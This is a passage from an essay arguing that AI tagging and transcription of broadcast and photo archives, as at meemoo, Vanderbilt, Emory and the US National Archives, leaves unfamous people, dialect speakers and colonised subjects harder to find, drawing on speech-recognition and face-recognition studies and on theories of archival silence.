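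*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper's large-v3 model on recordings without speech, and the model invented text for 86.88 per cent of them. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced this to 27.33 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested three newer systems on noise recordings, and they produced text for 25 to 29 per cent of the files. The paper's own system did so for 4.5 per cent. The two papers used different recordings, so their results cannot show whether newer systems invent text less often.

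These tests consist entirely of noise, music and silence, and the software would do much better on a normal news bulletin. But archives hold plenty of similar material, such as title music, crowd scenes, silent film and hissing tape. If the software invents a sentence about a strike for silent harbour footage, a search for strikes may return that footage. Anyone who plays it will see the mistake at once, but a researcher counting how often a channel mentioned strikes may include it without playing it.

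*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that invented text is more common in Whisper's transcripts of people who make long pauses, a symptom of aphasia, which is a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The transcript of an interview with a stroke survivor is therefore more likely to contain words the survivor never said. The paper also notes that developers have trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to them.

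Archives will find hallucinated sentences hard to detect. Jasiński and colleagues tried several methods on recordings of real speech that people had annotated. Programs that examined the text caught most hallucinations when they could compare it with a correct transcript, but did worse without one. Archives use speech recognition because they have no correct transcript. The best method examined the speech recognition model's internal states, which an archive can do if it runs the model itself but generally not if it buys transcripts from a cloud service.

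### Names, faces and skin colour

Vanderbilt wanted to use face recognition to chart when public figures appeared on each network, but shelved it after consulting the Internet Archive and the GDELT Project. The case shows a risk that the staff foresaw, not an actual misidentification. The staff did accept errors in spoken names. Abstractors used to look up any name that did not appear on screen, and Anderson and Duran acknowledge that machine transcripts brought more misspelled and missing names.

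To reduce misspellings, the archive listed the 600 names that appeared most often in the news under each president and gave the lists to the professional transcribers whose transcripts it used to adapt the speech model. This helps people who were already prominent. Anderson and Duran expect more mistakes in non-English names, because the model was trained on American media, and want later projects to prioritize correcting them. Someone with an unusual name who appeared on the news once is therefore among the most likely to have their name misspelled, and has the fewest other clips through which a researcher might find them.

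Descriptions of pictures can also vary with who is in them. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky recorded the apparent skin colour and gender of 28,315 people in a standard collection of photographs and compared the captions that software wrote for them. Captions for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differed in quality, sentiment and word choice, and the differences were larger in newer systems than in older ones. Today's models are different, so the study does not show how large the gap is now, but it is a reason not to assume that a better model will have a smaller one.

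### What people prefer

The best evidence in favour of machine descriptions comes from Emory University in Atlanta, which holds more than 12,000 photographs of African American life that a dealer assembled. Most have no information beyond what the picture contains. For *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration*, Roke asked 118 students and staff at the entrance to the university's library to compare the existing descriptions with versions by Anthropic's Claude and with human-machine hybrids. Ninety-six of them, or 81 per cent, preferred the machine or hybrid versions.

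In a separate assessment of a prototype, 98 per cent of the output met Roke's standard for plain, accessible language, but only 68 per cent met her standard for accuracy. Most errors came from misreading writing on the photographs. Claude also tended to infer personal relationships that the pictures did not clearly show, although Roke says outright inventions were rare.

One of the sample photographs shows why people can prefer a less accurate description. The old record for a studio portrait repeated the printed caption, which names Blanch Thompson, manager of the Brown Skin Models. Claude's version described her headdress, beaded top and fringed skirt, but its title spelled her name "Blach". An undergraduate said the old text offered only "information I could have gathered myself", which is a reasonable complaint from someone looking at the picture, but a researcher still searching for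 it needs the correctly spelled name.

People can also prefer a description without knowing whether it is accurate. Anyone can tell which description is fuller or easier to read, but checking a date or a family relationship requires evidence from outside the description, such as a playbill or another photograph of the same sitter. Readers who lack that evidence won't rate a description lower for a fluent mistake, and the mistake may even make it more appealing to them.

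Abele, Anders and colleagues (2025) found the opposite preference in *ArchiveGPT*. They showed 40 photographs from a German archaeological collection to 139 people, 29 of them experts in archives or archaeology. Each photograph had one description by a specialist and one by the model InternVL2. Participants rated the specialists' descriptions as more accurate and more useful, even though the researchers had picked the best of three machine drafts for each photograph. The experiment left out the labels on the original cards, so these accuracy ratings were also partly impressions. Participants correctly identified whether a specialist or the model had written a description 62 per cent of the time, and the machine descriptions they rated most accurate were the hardest to recognise as machine-written.

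Much of the conflict probably comes from what the machine descriptions were compared with. Abele and colleagues had specialists write new descriptions to a template, while the Emory participants saw old captions that often contained little. The results support premise 3 where an archive has almost no description, and count against it where a machine description would replace a specialist's. For the Emory collection, Roke puts staff time at about $10 per photograph and the machine's work at five cents, or roughly $120,000 against $600 in total. An archive that spent a tenth of the difference on checking names and dates could correct many of the errors that readers at the library door had no way to notice.

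## People, voices and topics that go unlabelled

A checker at Emory who opened the record for "Blach" Thompson could correct the spelling because the record included the name. If the model had left the name out, the record would have described a woman in a beaded top, with no sign that anything was missing.

Omissions are harder to deal with than errors because users may complain about a wrong tag, but when a tag is missing, the people who might have noticed the omission don't find the item.

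Missing tags also take far more work to find than wrong ones. Suppose 100 clips in an archive of 100,000 show a certain union official, and the software tags 60 of them with her name. Staff can check those tags by watching 60 clips. The other 40 are scattered among the 99,940 clips without her name, so staff picking from these at random would watch about 2,500 for each one they found. An archive can therefore show with little work that its tags are accurate, which seems to support premise 3 of the low-risk argument, but it won't learn much about what the tags leave out.

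### Finding faces in Flanders

The Flemish archive institute meemoo stores digital collections for more than 180 organisations. From 2021 to 2023 it used AI to describe the holdings of about 120 of them. *Metadata creation and enrichment using artificial intelligence at meemoo* (Magnus, Priem and colleagues, 2025) explains the process in enough detail to show at which steps people go unlabelled.

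Two open-source programs look for faces in the video frames, and another program, MagFace, reduces each face to a list of numbers. The system follows a face through a shot and then merges its appearances in different shots into a cluster, which represents one person in one video. For technical and legal reasons, it keeps only the three best pictures from each cluster and their lists of numbers, but it records every interval in which the person is on screen.

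Next, the system compares those three lists of numbers with the ten most similar lists in a reference set of public figures. If they are close enough and consistently match the same figure, the system labels the person in the video with that figure's name and a certainty score; otherwise it leaves the person unnamed. Face recognition therefore makes only people in the reference set findable in the 124,000 hours of video, however often or clearly anyone else appears.

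Unnamed people can still be identified when a program groups their faces across videos and shows archivists the ones that appear most often. An archivist who recognises someone can add the name and a few pictures, which may come from the footage itself. The matching runs overnight, so by the next day the person can be found in every partner's videos. For example, if an archivist at the Flemish Parliament labels a politician, that politician can also be found in a museum's film of an exhibition opening. Few small archives could afford a system like this on their own.

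Face recognition linked 2,500 public figures to at least one video each and added names to 40,293 videos. meemoo's *GIVE metadata project* page reports that about 88,000 videos were processed, so more than half received no name from this step. Some of those presumably show no faces, or only people whom nobody would want to name. Others must show people who belong in the reference set but are missing from it, since Magnus and colleagues write that thousands of unnamed people appear frequently and could be added if relevant.

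Magnus and colleagues describe the quality of recognition as exceptionally high, with errors mainly involving twins or mistakes in the reference set, but this describes only the names the system assigned. The project also checked for bias. According to an interview published by Ordina, the contractor that helped build the system, a working group chose 20 people from the reference set, and the team tested whether the system detected and recognised them in 30 videos. A test this small can catch only large differences between groups, and because all 20 people were already in the reference set, it could not show who was missing from it.

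### Who counts as a public figure

Software proposes faces, but a person decides whether to add someone to the reference set. meemoo developed guidelines in discussions with archivists, AI experts and public figures who might themselves be added. The guidelines cover who may add a public figure and which photographs are acceptable.

The sources used to build the reference set mattered as much as its rules. An earlier pilot, meemoo's *FAME*, drew on records of who had sat in the Flemish Parliament or taken part in a theatre production, and collected portraits partly from Wikimedia Commons, the free image library. The software found nearly 1,700 of the roughly 6,000 people on the pilot's list in the four participating collections. For some collections, the existing metadata was too poor to build a full reference set. Face recognition therefore worked best for people who were already well described.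 It also works best with five to ten portraits taken at different ages, which a career politician is much more likely to have than someone who led one strike.

For faces outside the list, meemoo assumed that people who appear more often are probably more relevant. Some shortcut like this is unavoidable because archivists can't consider every face one by one. In a later project with Flemish broadcasters, meemoo (2025) counted 290,000 detected faces. Naming someone who appears in 200 videos also improves 200 descriptions with one decision.

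But frequency measures how often producers filmed someone. At Vanderbilt, ranking names by frequency usually put the reporter first, and a face that appears every night may likewise belong to a newsreader, while a witness to a disaster might appear only once. When archives are pooled, a campaigner who appears in 15 programmes from one town will rank below a minor national politician who appears in 40 across Flanders. The broadcasters in meemoo's *Shared AI* project discussed whether someone who matters in a region is also relevant enough to identify at the Flemish level.

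meemoo's *Visual Name Authority* project starts from names instead of faces. It combines lists of people kept by 26 partners, including an archive of women's history, and links the names to portraits. A feminist organiser who was seldom on television could enter the reference set this way. The project was due to finish in September 2026. Even a complete merger of these lists would still leave out anyone whose name no partner had recorded, or whose portrait no partner could find.

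### Recordings without a transcript

meemoo also ran speech recognition on its audio and video, and transcribed more than 110,000 of about 170,000 hours. It skipped recordings without speech and recordings whose language the software could not determine with enough certainty. Skipping silent film is sensible, given how readily some systems invent sentences for it. Skipping speech in an uncertain language also prevents nonsense from entering the catalogue, but it leaves real speakers without a transcript. The figure of nearly 60,000 untranscribed hours combines the two cases, so it doesn't show how much speech the archive lost.

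Accents and mixed languages are likely to cause much of the uncertainty. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested language identification on UNESCO radio recordings made between 1952 and 1980. The best model identified the language correctly in 91 per cent of 484 recordings. The paper also tested English spoken as a second language in the European Parliament. The newest version of Whisper recognised it as English 94.5 per cent of the time, and the two older versions did so 72.7 per cent of the time. Another multilingual model did so 11.1 per cent of the time.

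Even when a system transcribes a recording, its language setting may cause it to leave out some of the speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems on 100 recordings that joined an English passage to one in another language. With only English selected, three of the systems left out the other passage in 86 to 99 per cent of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33 to 46 per cent. The recordings were artificial, with a different speaker for each language, and the study tested dictation rather than archive transcription. But an archive that sets its software to Dutch could lose the sentences in which an interviewee switches to Turkish, and the transcript might show no gap.

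These omissions can also affect the same item. A silent amateur film of women working in a textile mill, for example, has no transcript in which to detect names. If none of the women are in the reference set, the film would go through meemoo's whole process without gaining a new label. A film with sound would do better, but the labels that meemoo extracts from transcripts are people, places and organisations. A researcher could find the film by a subject such as "piecework" only if someone on the recording used the word.

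### Forgotten faces and changing voices

Experience at Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, suggests that larger reference sets will not be easy to maintain. *Bridging the operational gap in AI for efficient historical archive documentation*, a March 2026 article by Rai researchers Messina and Montagnuolo, reports that face recognition names personalities in archive film faster and more accurately than people do. However, it performs poorly on historical figures who are relatively obscure at the time of annotation and rarely appear in modern digital media.

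Who gets identified depends partly on when the footage is tagged, because well-known people can be forgotten. A trade unionist whom every viewer in Turin recognised in 1955 may be unknown to today's archivist and have no portrait online, while a junior official in the same report who later became prime minister will have thousands. Software that tags the report now will identify the official but may miss the trade unionist. Messina and Montagnuolo conclude that an archive needs a process for continually updating its gallery of personalities as well as a recognition model.

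Radio archives have only voices to work with, and Messina and Montagnuolo consider reference sets of voices much harder to build. A voiceprint, the set of numbers that represents a voice, changes with the microphone, background noise and overlapping speech. Speaker recognition is also less reliable on short samples, so it is less likely to correctly identify someone who spoke for ten seconds in a street interview.

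Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed measured two further problems by comparing voiceprints of the same speakers, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. The median score fell as the time between recordings grew, levelling off at about ten years. It also fell when the language changed, from 0.76 for two recordings in the same language to 0.60 for recordings in different languages. If an archive accepted only matches above 0.60, it would miss the same person about half the time when the two recordings were in different languages. A diplomat who gave speeches in French and interviews in Arabic might be findable only in French. Lowering the threshold would recover more of the interviews but give more of them the wrong name.

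### Names in a colonial photograph collection

The clearest figures on who goes unnamed come from Gavali and colleagues' analysis of all 62,519 records of the colonial photographs in Frankfurt. Of the records that describe someone as European, 22.0 per cent name an individual, compared with 3.5 per cent of those that describe someone as African. Even the lower figure overstates how often ordinary Africans are named, because most of those entries are either titled rulers, such as Samuel Maharero and Hendrik Witbooi, or descriptions in place of names, such as "2 plantation workers".

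This gap comes from how the photographs were collected and catalogued, not from AI. The German Colonial Society and its successors collected them between 1887 and 1943, and the librarians who later catalogued them had no resources to find out who was in them. Many of the names may never have been written down, which archivists call an archival silence, and no model can name a face it has no reference for. In other cases the information may survive unused. For example, staff have transcribed the writing on the envelopes for 67.2 per cent of records, but the search system does not index the transcriptions.

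Entity linking can repeat gaps in its knowledge base, because the program can't choose the right person if that person has no entry. Gavali and colleagues cite research showing that reference knowledge bases cover colonised people poorly. They also note that many programs rank the best-known candidate highest, which favours nationalities with more entries. An African clerk who shares a name with a European missionary could therefore receive the missionary's identifier.

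The effect can be considerable even if the program treats every name the same way. Out of 1,000 records of each kind, 220 European records and 35 African ones would carry a name. If, for illustration, 80 per cent of the named Europeans and 40 per cent of the named Africans had entries, the program could link 176 European records and 14 African ones. The ratio of European to African records would rise from about 6 to 1 among named records to more than 12 to 1 among linked ones.

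Linking a person to an entry can also make them findable under more than one name. Someone who searches for the colonial governor Emin Pascha can find records under his birth name, Eduard Schnitzer, if both names lead to the same entry. A person without an entry is recorded under whatever spelling the cataloguer used. In the *Shared AI* project, meemoo's partners linked 833,900 persons from broadcast transcripts to Wikidata, a total that excludes anyone without a Wikidata entry.

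Some of this can be fixed. A program can rank candidates by the words around a name instead of by fame, and it can report no match when no entry fits. Archivists can also add people to the knowledge base from other sources, recording their various names and how certain the identification is. Gavali and colleagues recommend that experts validate these additions. This is slow work, but an entry made for one photograph would help every archive that links to the same knowledge base.

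### What an average error rate hides

Name detection and entity linking depend on the transcript, and transcripts are worse for some speakers than for others. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition on children's stories from the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk. The best model had a word error rate of 9 per cent on Standard German and 31 per cent on regional dialects. The dialect figure somewhat overstates the errors because it counts some acceptable wordings as mistakes, and people who rated the transcripts gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. But professional speakers read the stories aloud, so an archive's street interviews would probably be harder to transcribe.

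Differences between languages are larger. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) gives Whisper an error score of 3.1 for Dutch, 29.5 for Luxembourgish and 207.8 for Amharic. Scores can exceed 100 because added text counts as an error. Another model, SeamlessM4T, did much better on Amharic, with a score of 23.9, but worse on Māori, with 54.7 against Whisper's 13.4. An archive that chooses a model for its main language therefore also affects, perhaps unknowingly, how well it serves people who speak its other languages.

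Poor sound adds to the problem. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), the error rate was 7.3 per cent for difficult audio and 4.65 per cent for normal audio. Error rates were much higher when Mansoor and colleagues tested speech recorded by a distant microphone with other people talking. They ranged from 38.7 to 94.9 per cent, mostly because the systems left words out. Differences like these could produce the uneven tagging in the earlier factory example.

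An average error rate can hide how often a system gets names wrong. In the English test by Mansoor and colleagues, 183 of 10,776 words belonged to names. The system with the largest gap wrote 81.4 per cent of those words correctly, against 91.1 per cent of other words. It got about 34 of the 183 wrong, but the gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate. The test had a single speaker, and for the other systems the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) also reports, from experience with Swiss German, that most of the Whisper errors that make a transcript harder to understand now involve names.

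In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, a study of accents, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) used a variant of Whisper to transcribe conversations with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings were clear, but errors affected about 10 per cent of the content. The software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. It turned Eccleshill, a district of Bradford, into "a cool little", and a remark about learning Urdu in Bradford into "You can do it in Brazil". A mistake like the last one makes the recording turn up in searches for Brazil instead of Bradford.

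The more often a speaker says a name, the less likely the software is to miss it altogether. If the software misses "Bradford" a quarter of the time and its mistakes are independent, a report that mentions the city once has a 25 per cent chance of losing the name, while a report that mentions it four times has a 0.4 per cent chance. In practice the mistakes are probably not independent, since the software may fail on one speaker's pronunciation every time. Even so, it is much less likely to lose a programme's main subjects than the people and places mentioned in passing, and a passing mention may be the archive's only record of a person or place.

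*Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports that oral historians in New Zealand often write a time-coded index of the people and places in an interview instead of a full transcript. For them, a transcript that is 90 per cent accurate but loses the names lacks the most useful part. Reviewers can't be relied on to restore the names. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrongly transcribed place names, even though the audio was good. This weakens premise 3 and also premise 4, that people can see and correct errors.

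### The reply that nobody could find them before

A defender of AI-generated metadata can answer that most of these people were unfindable before AI too. The women in the silent mill film were no easier to find in 2015, and the Bradford conversations had no transcript. If a system makes some people findable and leaves the rest as hard to find as before, nobody seems to be worse off.

In absolute numbers, AI tagging can make less prominent people easier to find, even when it labels well-known people more often. Suppose an archive has 1,000 clips of well-known politicians talking about housing and 1,000 clips of local campaigners on the same subject. Before AI tagging, a subject search can find 100 of the politicians' clips and 50 of the campaigners'. Afterwards, it can find 800 and 150. The number of campaigners' clips that can be found triples, and they would have missed that gain if the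 archive had refused to use AI.

Campaigners' share of the findable clips has nevertheless fallen from a third to about 16 per cent. A results page of ten clips drawn evenly from the matches would once have included three or four of campaigners and would now include one or two. This is the displacement described earlier, and it is a real loss for any campaigner whose clip has been pushed off the first page.

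Researchers may also change their habits. A historian who knows that a catalogue labels programmes only as "news" will browse by date and may come across a campaigner by accident. If a search returns 950 clips, she has much less reason to browse. A loss of such chance discoveries is plausible, though harder to measure than a change in search results.

The argument that AI tags are better than no tags does not apply where software replaces people who used to record names, as at Vanderbilt. A description made today can omit someone whose name an abstractor would have recorded in 2010.

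An archive can also fine-tune a standard model by training it further on speech it transcribes badly. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Whisper on Dutch speech from groups it served poorly cut word error rates by 65 per cent for elderly native speakers and 81 per cent for native children. Older recordings can benefit too. Coats, in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, reduced errors by an average of 37 per cent on conversations recorded in the southern United States between 1969 and 1983. Fine-tuning needs accurate transcripts, which a small archive may not be able to afford. A national institute that processes 170,000 hours for 120 partners is in a better position to pay for them. For such an institute, the comparison in premise 3 should include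 an improved system as well as the standard one and an empty catalogue.

### Reasons to leave people unnamed

Some people benefit from being hard to find. A woman filmed by a news crew in a hospital waiting room in 1985 did not agree to let anyone who knows her name find the clip forty years later. If a broadcast archive named everyone in its footage, people could use it to trace private lives, and mistaken matches would link people to events they had nothing to do with.

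The law also favours limiting recognition to public figures. meemoo's *Facial recognition* article explains that Belgian law generally requires people's permission to use their image, but presumes permission from public figures during their public activities. EU data protection law prohibits processing faces to identify people unless an exception applies. meemoo relies on its public-interest task and on rules for archiving, and it assessed the risks before it began. Recognising only public figures reduces the legal difficulty and the possible harm. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed defend their UNESCO experiments on similar grounds.

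These are strong reasons for leaving private, living people out of a face reference set, but they justify only some of the gaps. Almost everyone in the Frankfurt photographs is dead, so privacy gives little reason to leave the African people in them unnamed, although their descendants may well have views about who should name them and how. Privacy is also no reason for the name of a district or a temple to be missing from a transcript.

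The difficult cases are people who acted publicly without becoming famous, such as a shop steward who addressed a rally or a tenant who spoke for her building. Their public role is a reason to name them, but they may have expected their television appearance to be forgotten. An archive could decide case by case, or let people ask to be added or removed. It could also tag the rally, the employer and the occupation without naming anyone. A historian could then find the shop steward's speech by its subject, but nobody could use his face to search the rest of the archive.

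## From search results to public memory and debate

A historian who finds the shop steward's speech may quote it in a book, and a producer may use it in a documentary. If neither finds it, people who have never used an archive won't hear it either. Under premise 5 of the low-risk argument, this can't happen, because any remaining effect of tagging stays inside the archive.

A description can affect public memory only if it changes what a search returns, the results change what journalists, producers, teachers and historians use, and their choices change what the public sees and remembers. The evidence gets weaker with each step. Researchers have directly tested how descriptions affect searches, as in the Australian experiment where subject indexing helped searchers find an estimated 82 per cent more relevant items. The best evidence on how search affects use is a count of the newspapers that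 Canadian historians mentioned before and after two of them became searchable online. The count is large, but it isn't an experiment. The evidence on public memory consists of individual cases and some experiments with web search results, and none of those experiments tested an archive.

### Silences and storerooms

Archival silence is the absence, from what an archive holds or can deliver, of people and events that existed. The Haitian anthropologist Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, distinguished four moments at which silences enter history:

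1. the making of sources, when somebody records an event or fails to
2. the making of archives, when somebody keeps the record or discards it
3. the making of narratives, when somebody retrieves records and tells a story from them
4. the making of history "in the final instance", when people decide in hindsight which stories matter

A dock strike could drop out of history because no camera crew came, because the broadcaster wiped the tape, because a researcher's search missed the report, or because nobody read the book that covered it. AI descriptions mostly affect which records people retrieve, although writing them is also part of making an archive. Trouillot expected such overlaps, and he meant his moments as conceptual tools rather than a realistic account of how any one narrative comes about.

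Trouillot used his examples to show why different silences in the historical record need different remedies. One of his chapters is about a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and was later forgotten by historians. The evidence was already in the sources, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. He argued that the Revolution as a whole was neglected because people at the time found it unthinkable, so their records already treated it as insignificant. Better tags might help a researcher find someone like the colonel, but they can do little about records that dismissed the event from the start. Software that summarises a news report in the reporter's own terms will probably repeat that kind of silence.

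Trouillot also used strikes to explain what a description has to contain. It is not enough to say that workers stayed away from the factory, since they might have agreed to stay home if it snowed. They are on strike only if they think they are, so a competent account needs their reasons, quoted or paraphrased. A summary that reads "Workers gather at a gate" can describe everyone in the picture accurately without recording that they are on strike.

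In *Canon and Archive* (2010), Aleida Assmann distinguished what a culture actively circulates, the canon, from what it merely stores, the archive. She compared them to a museum's show rooms, which hold a few prestigious objects, and its cellar, which holds many more. Things in the cellar survive, but people can stop noticing and using them. Assmann counted this neglect as a passive form of forgetting and called it "preservative forgetting", a term she borrowed from the German writer F. G. Jünger.

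Premise 1 of the low-risk argument, that tagging leaves the content unaltered, is therefore reassuring only about what Assmann called the archive. An undamaged recording that nobody finds is a good example of preservative forgetting. Search results are not a canon either, because they can change overnight, whereas Assmann insisted that a canon "is not a hit-list" because it outlives the generations that inherit it. If tagging affects the canon at all, it probably does so slowly, by changing which stored items people come across and can promote.

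### What historians used once they could search

In 2002 two Canadian newspapers, the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail*, became searchable through online databases. As in the Dutch newspaper archive, users searched text that software had extracted from scanned pages. In his 2013 article *Illusionary Order*, Milligan asked whether historians' sources had changed as a result. He collected 1,025 dissertations on Canadian history from 1997 to 2010, totaling 444,708 pages, and wrote a program to count how often each newspaper's name appeared.

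| Newspaper | Mentions in 1998 (67 dissertations) | Mentions in 2010 (69 dissertations) |
|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star* | 74 | 753 |
| *Globe and Mail* | 58 | 708 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | 136 | 162 |
| *Toronto Telegram* | 31 | 19 |

The *Gazette* and the *Telegram* had no database of similar prominence. Before digitisation, the *Gazette* appeared more often than either of the Toronto papers that later overtook it. The average share of dissertations that mentioned the *Globe and Mail* at least once rose from 28 per cent between 1997 and 2002 to 42 per cent between 2005 and 2010. The number of mentions grew much faster than this share, so most of the increase came from historians relying on the paper more heavily.

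A single dissertation can distort such counts. In 2008, one accounted for more than half of all mentions of the *Globe and Mail*. Milligan removed the most extreme tenth of the data, and the rise remained. Because a dissertation takes at least three years, he had predicted that the effect would appear from 2005, and it did.

Other changes in the same years also made students want sources they could use from home. Universities enrolled more doctoral students without a matching increase in money for research travel, governments wanted students to finish sooner, and the national archive was cutting its services for visitors. But students could only turn to the newspapers that somebody had put online. A bigger problem with applying the result to AI tags is that the databases gave historians home access and keyword search at the same time, while tagging a collection that is already online changes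 only the search. Milligan thought keyword search was the main attraction, because paging through the databases was slower and more tedious than using microfilm, but he did not test this.

Milligan also looked for changes in what the dissertations were about, and here premise 5 holds up better. Neither the broad topics nor the provinces and cities that authors mentioned clearly changed. A statistical analysis of word clusters found a few shifts, including a decline in the economic history of eastern Canada, but he could not establish that the databases had caused them. Historians seem to have kept asking much the same questions while drawing on a different set of newspapers to answer them.

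That can still alter an account, particularly if the search is faulty. The kind of software probably used to convert these newspapers to text got about 80 to 90 per cent of the main text right. Milligan gives the example of a 1973 strike at a company called Artistic Woodwork. A search of the *Globe and Mail* found the page where the report continued but missed the front page, which had the headline, the picture and the beginning of the story. A historian who relied on the search would have had reason to think that the paper had kept the strike off its front page.

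### What the ranking experiments tested

Some researchers have directly tested whether the order of search results changes people's opinions. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* recounts that the first study, published in 2015, consisted of five randomised experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of at least 20 per cent of undecided voters. The proposed explanation is that people mostly search for simple facts and find the right answer at the top, so they learn to trust whatever is there.

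Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the procedure with subjects other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views on the topic (artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality). Each participant read short summaries of both sides, stated an opinion, and then spent up to 15 minutes with an imitation search engine that offered 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to one side, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Participants then stated their opinions again.

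The number of people who chose the side favoured by the search ranking rose by 25.0 per cent for artificial intelligence, 30.9 per cent for fracking and 17.8 per cent for homosexuality. These increases are relative to the number who chose that side before searching. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw a biased ranking, and the number choosing the favoured side rose from 124 before searching to 155 afterwards. Support rose from 50 to 63 per cent of the group, a net shift of about one person in eight.

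Knowing about the bias may not help much. In the same experiment, 38 per cent of those who saw a biased ranking noticed it, and Epstein and Li describe an earlier experiment in which the few people who noticed shifted further than the rest. Labelling an archive's summaries as machine-written may therefore not protect readers from a biased ranking.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Epstein led both the original study and this replication, although he and Li list other full or partial replications. They collected the data in 2016 from an online pool of paid workers. Participants gave their second opinion right after searching, so the results don't show what they believed a month later.

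People with strong views respond differently to biased search results. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) gave 257 such people results that leaned against their position on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Those who saw the more biased rankings opened more of the opposing material but tended to do less on the search page overall. Across the whole study, 19 per cent of participants entered queries and looked at results without opening any, and Cau and Tintarev suspect that these people were reacting against what they saw.

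None of these experiments tested an archive, and their rankings were far more lopsided than uneven tagging is likely to produce. In the factory example, union reports fell from 5 in every ten results to 4.4, whereas Epstein and Li ranked all the results favoring one side first. Their result makes it plausible that a consistent tilt in an archive's results could influence people who are new to a subject, but it gives no basis for estimating how much.

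### The American Story

Some archives now use AI tags to choose what the public sees. On 21 November 2025 the National Archives Museum in Washington opened *The American Story*, a permanent nine-gallery exhibition that was part of a $40 million renovation. Visitors choose topics at what the National Archives (2025) called "AI-driven portals", and the exhibition shows them matching records.

Most visitors to the museum came to see the Declaration of Independence, the Constitution and the Bill of Rights, and then left. The museum wanted to solve this long-standing problem. *Mining the National Archives*, by Madden, the head of the foundation that supports the museum, explains how the new system works. The archive has more than 750 million digitised records and objects, with descriptions so varied that even experienced researchers find the catalogue daunting. The museum and its technology partner,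 Cortina Productions, used machine learning to tag two million of these items consistently.

A visitor picks three topics from a list of 65, along with preferred types of record, such as photographs. The system saves these choices as a profile and adjusts it as she moves through the galleries. Screens beside the display cases offer three layers of material. Staff chose the first two, which cover the original document and related records, and the system produces the third automatically. If she chose railroads, space and women's rights and stops at the Emancipation Proclamation, the system looks for records that connect those topics with the proclamation and slavery. She can look at everything again at home.

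The tags therefore influence which of two million records a person sees during a visit of perhaps an hour or two. A record about a railroad strike might appear for this visitor if the software tagged it "railroads", but probably not if it was tagged only "labor". People had already narrowed the choice. The government keeps only 2 to 5 per cent of the records it produces each year, according to Axios' *National Archives bets on AI to modernize museum*. Less than 0.3 per cent of the digitised records went into the exhibition's system. Someone also drew up the 65 topics, and visitors cannot ask for any others.

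Staff reviewed and tested the tags repeatedly over several months, which Madden calls labour-intensive. He gives no error rate. Checking two million records at ten seconds each would take about 5,600 hours, or six people working full time for six months, so staff probably checked samples or the list of tags and left most records unchecked. NARA's inventory of AI projects still credits the system with freeing staff for other priorities.

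The designers say that the AI only organises records. "We're not doing anything generative," John McCarthy of Cortina told Axios. NARA says the system uses OpenAI's models to generate the tags and topics, but McCarthy evidently meant, correctly, that the exhibition invents no historical records, which is premise 1. In the same article he praised the system for "nudging visitors into new territory", which is an intended effect on what people see.

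Franck Cordes, who ran the archive's fundraising campaign, told Axios that the staff had built the system to cover every side of the Second World War without showing young children images of Nazi camps that would upset their parents. Most people would find that choice reasonable, but staff who make it must believe that the records they select affect how visitors understand the war.

Trouillot discussed a similar case, Disney's America, a history park that Disney planned in the 1990s. The company advertised the historians it had hired as consultants, and Trouillot accepted that the park could have been as factually sound as the average history book. He did not think factual accuracy was the main issue. Even if every record in *The American Story* is genuine, visitors can go home with quite different ideas of what mattered in American history, depending on what the system showed them.

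But the exhibition compares well with what it replaced. In Assmann's terms, it briefly moves records from the storeroom to the show rooms, where the three founding documents used to get nearly all the attention. It also displays more original records than the old galleries did, and visitors who skip the personalised layer still see what the curators chose.

### How found items get found again

The exhibition has a small feedback loop built in, since a visitor who taps on railroad records will get more of them. Archives as a whole can develop a larger loop. When a producer licenses a clip, staff check its rights and add names and a shot list. The fuller description then matches more searches, and another producer finds the clip.

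Fry reports that the British news company ITN uses viewers' comments on its YouTube channels to help decide what to curate and commission. Paying members of one channel have a say in which subjects and footage it explores, which may help ITN judge demand before it spends money on digitising. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but viewers can ask only for subjects they know about, and they learn about many of those from already published footage.

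Suppose an archive has 100 well-described clips and 100 poorly described ones, all equally interesting. Each year, a producer has a 10 per cent chance of using any given well-described clip and a 2 per cent chance of using any given poorly described one, and staff write a full description of every clip that is used. After ten years, producers will have used clips from the first group about 100 times and clips from the second about 27 times. In the second group, 18 clips will have gained a full description, and the other 82 will be as hard to find as at the start, although nobody decided to exclude them.

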